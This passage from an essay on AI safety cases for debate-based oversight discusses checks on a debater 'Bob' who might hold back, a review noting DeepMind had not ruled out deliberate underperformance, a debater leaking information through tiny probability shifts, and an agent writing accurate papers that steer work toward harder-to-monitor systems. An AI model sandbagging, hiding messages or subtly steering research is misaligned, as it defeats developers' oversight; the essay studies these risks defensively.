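As in software testing, coverage figures are better at exposing gaps than at ruling out errors, so they are more useful for challenging claim 1 than for supporting it. Developers could also compare the questions used in training with those asked in deployment to see where claim 3 depends most on retraining.

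Of the five, a residual-risk bound looks most like an exploration guarantee, because it estimates what one more attempt would find. But the bound would also be low if Bob were holding back. Two checks can expose this: a test that uses known flaws, if Bob fails to mention ones he can identify in another setting, and an independent searcher, if it finds refutations he left out.

Several reassuring results may be little better evidence than one, because tests that all rely on Bob trying his best can fail at once if he doesn't try.

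Reviewers raised this problem with a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued from test results that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose, and its tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested. The reviewers also hold that behavioural tests alone can't justify deployment when the stakes are high.

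### How software and aircraft engineers combine evidence

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for relying too much on developers finding no problems at release. Aircraft makers test their engines, for example by simulating bird strikes, but they also point to decisions made throughout design and development that reduce the chance of harm. Buhl and colleagues' sketch is less open to this criticism than most, because its argument rests on how training works and continues into deployment.

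Software developers also combine methods so that each covers gaps in the others. Amazon's developers wrote a simple Lean model of Cedar, the language for access rules mentioned earlier, and proved that the model has certain security properties. The proofs don't apply directly to the program customers run, which is written separately in Rust. The developers therefore run the model and the program on millions of generated inputs and check that the answers match. People still have to review whether the proved properties are the ones users need.

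The proofs about debate also concern a model, an idealised Bob, so developers need separate evidence that the trained Bob performs as well. When they already know the refutation of a claim, they can check whether he finds it, much as Cedar's developers compare answers. For other claims they have nothing to compare him with and would need an exploration guarantee.

### Harm from true statements

All four claims concern wrong answers, but a debater might also do harm by choosing which true things to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which a debater reports a series of probabilities. By shifting each one slightly, the debater can pass on information about something outside the debate. Small enough shifts don't affect who wins, but the information they carry adds up over many rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that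 the opponent look for a consistent bias across several rounds as well as for errors in each one. This reduces how much the debater can shift its reports but doesn't prevent the shifts completely.

Buhl and colleagues have a similar concern about research papers that are accurate but subtly misleading. For instance, an agent might spend a year writing accurate papers that all recommend work on systems that are harder to monitor. A debater that checked each paper for false statements would find nothing to refute.
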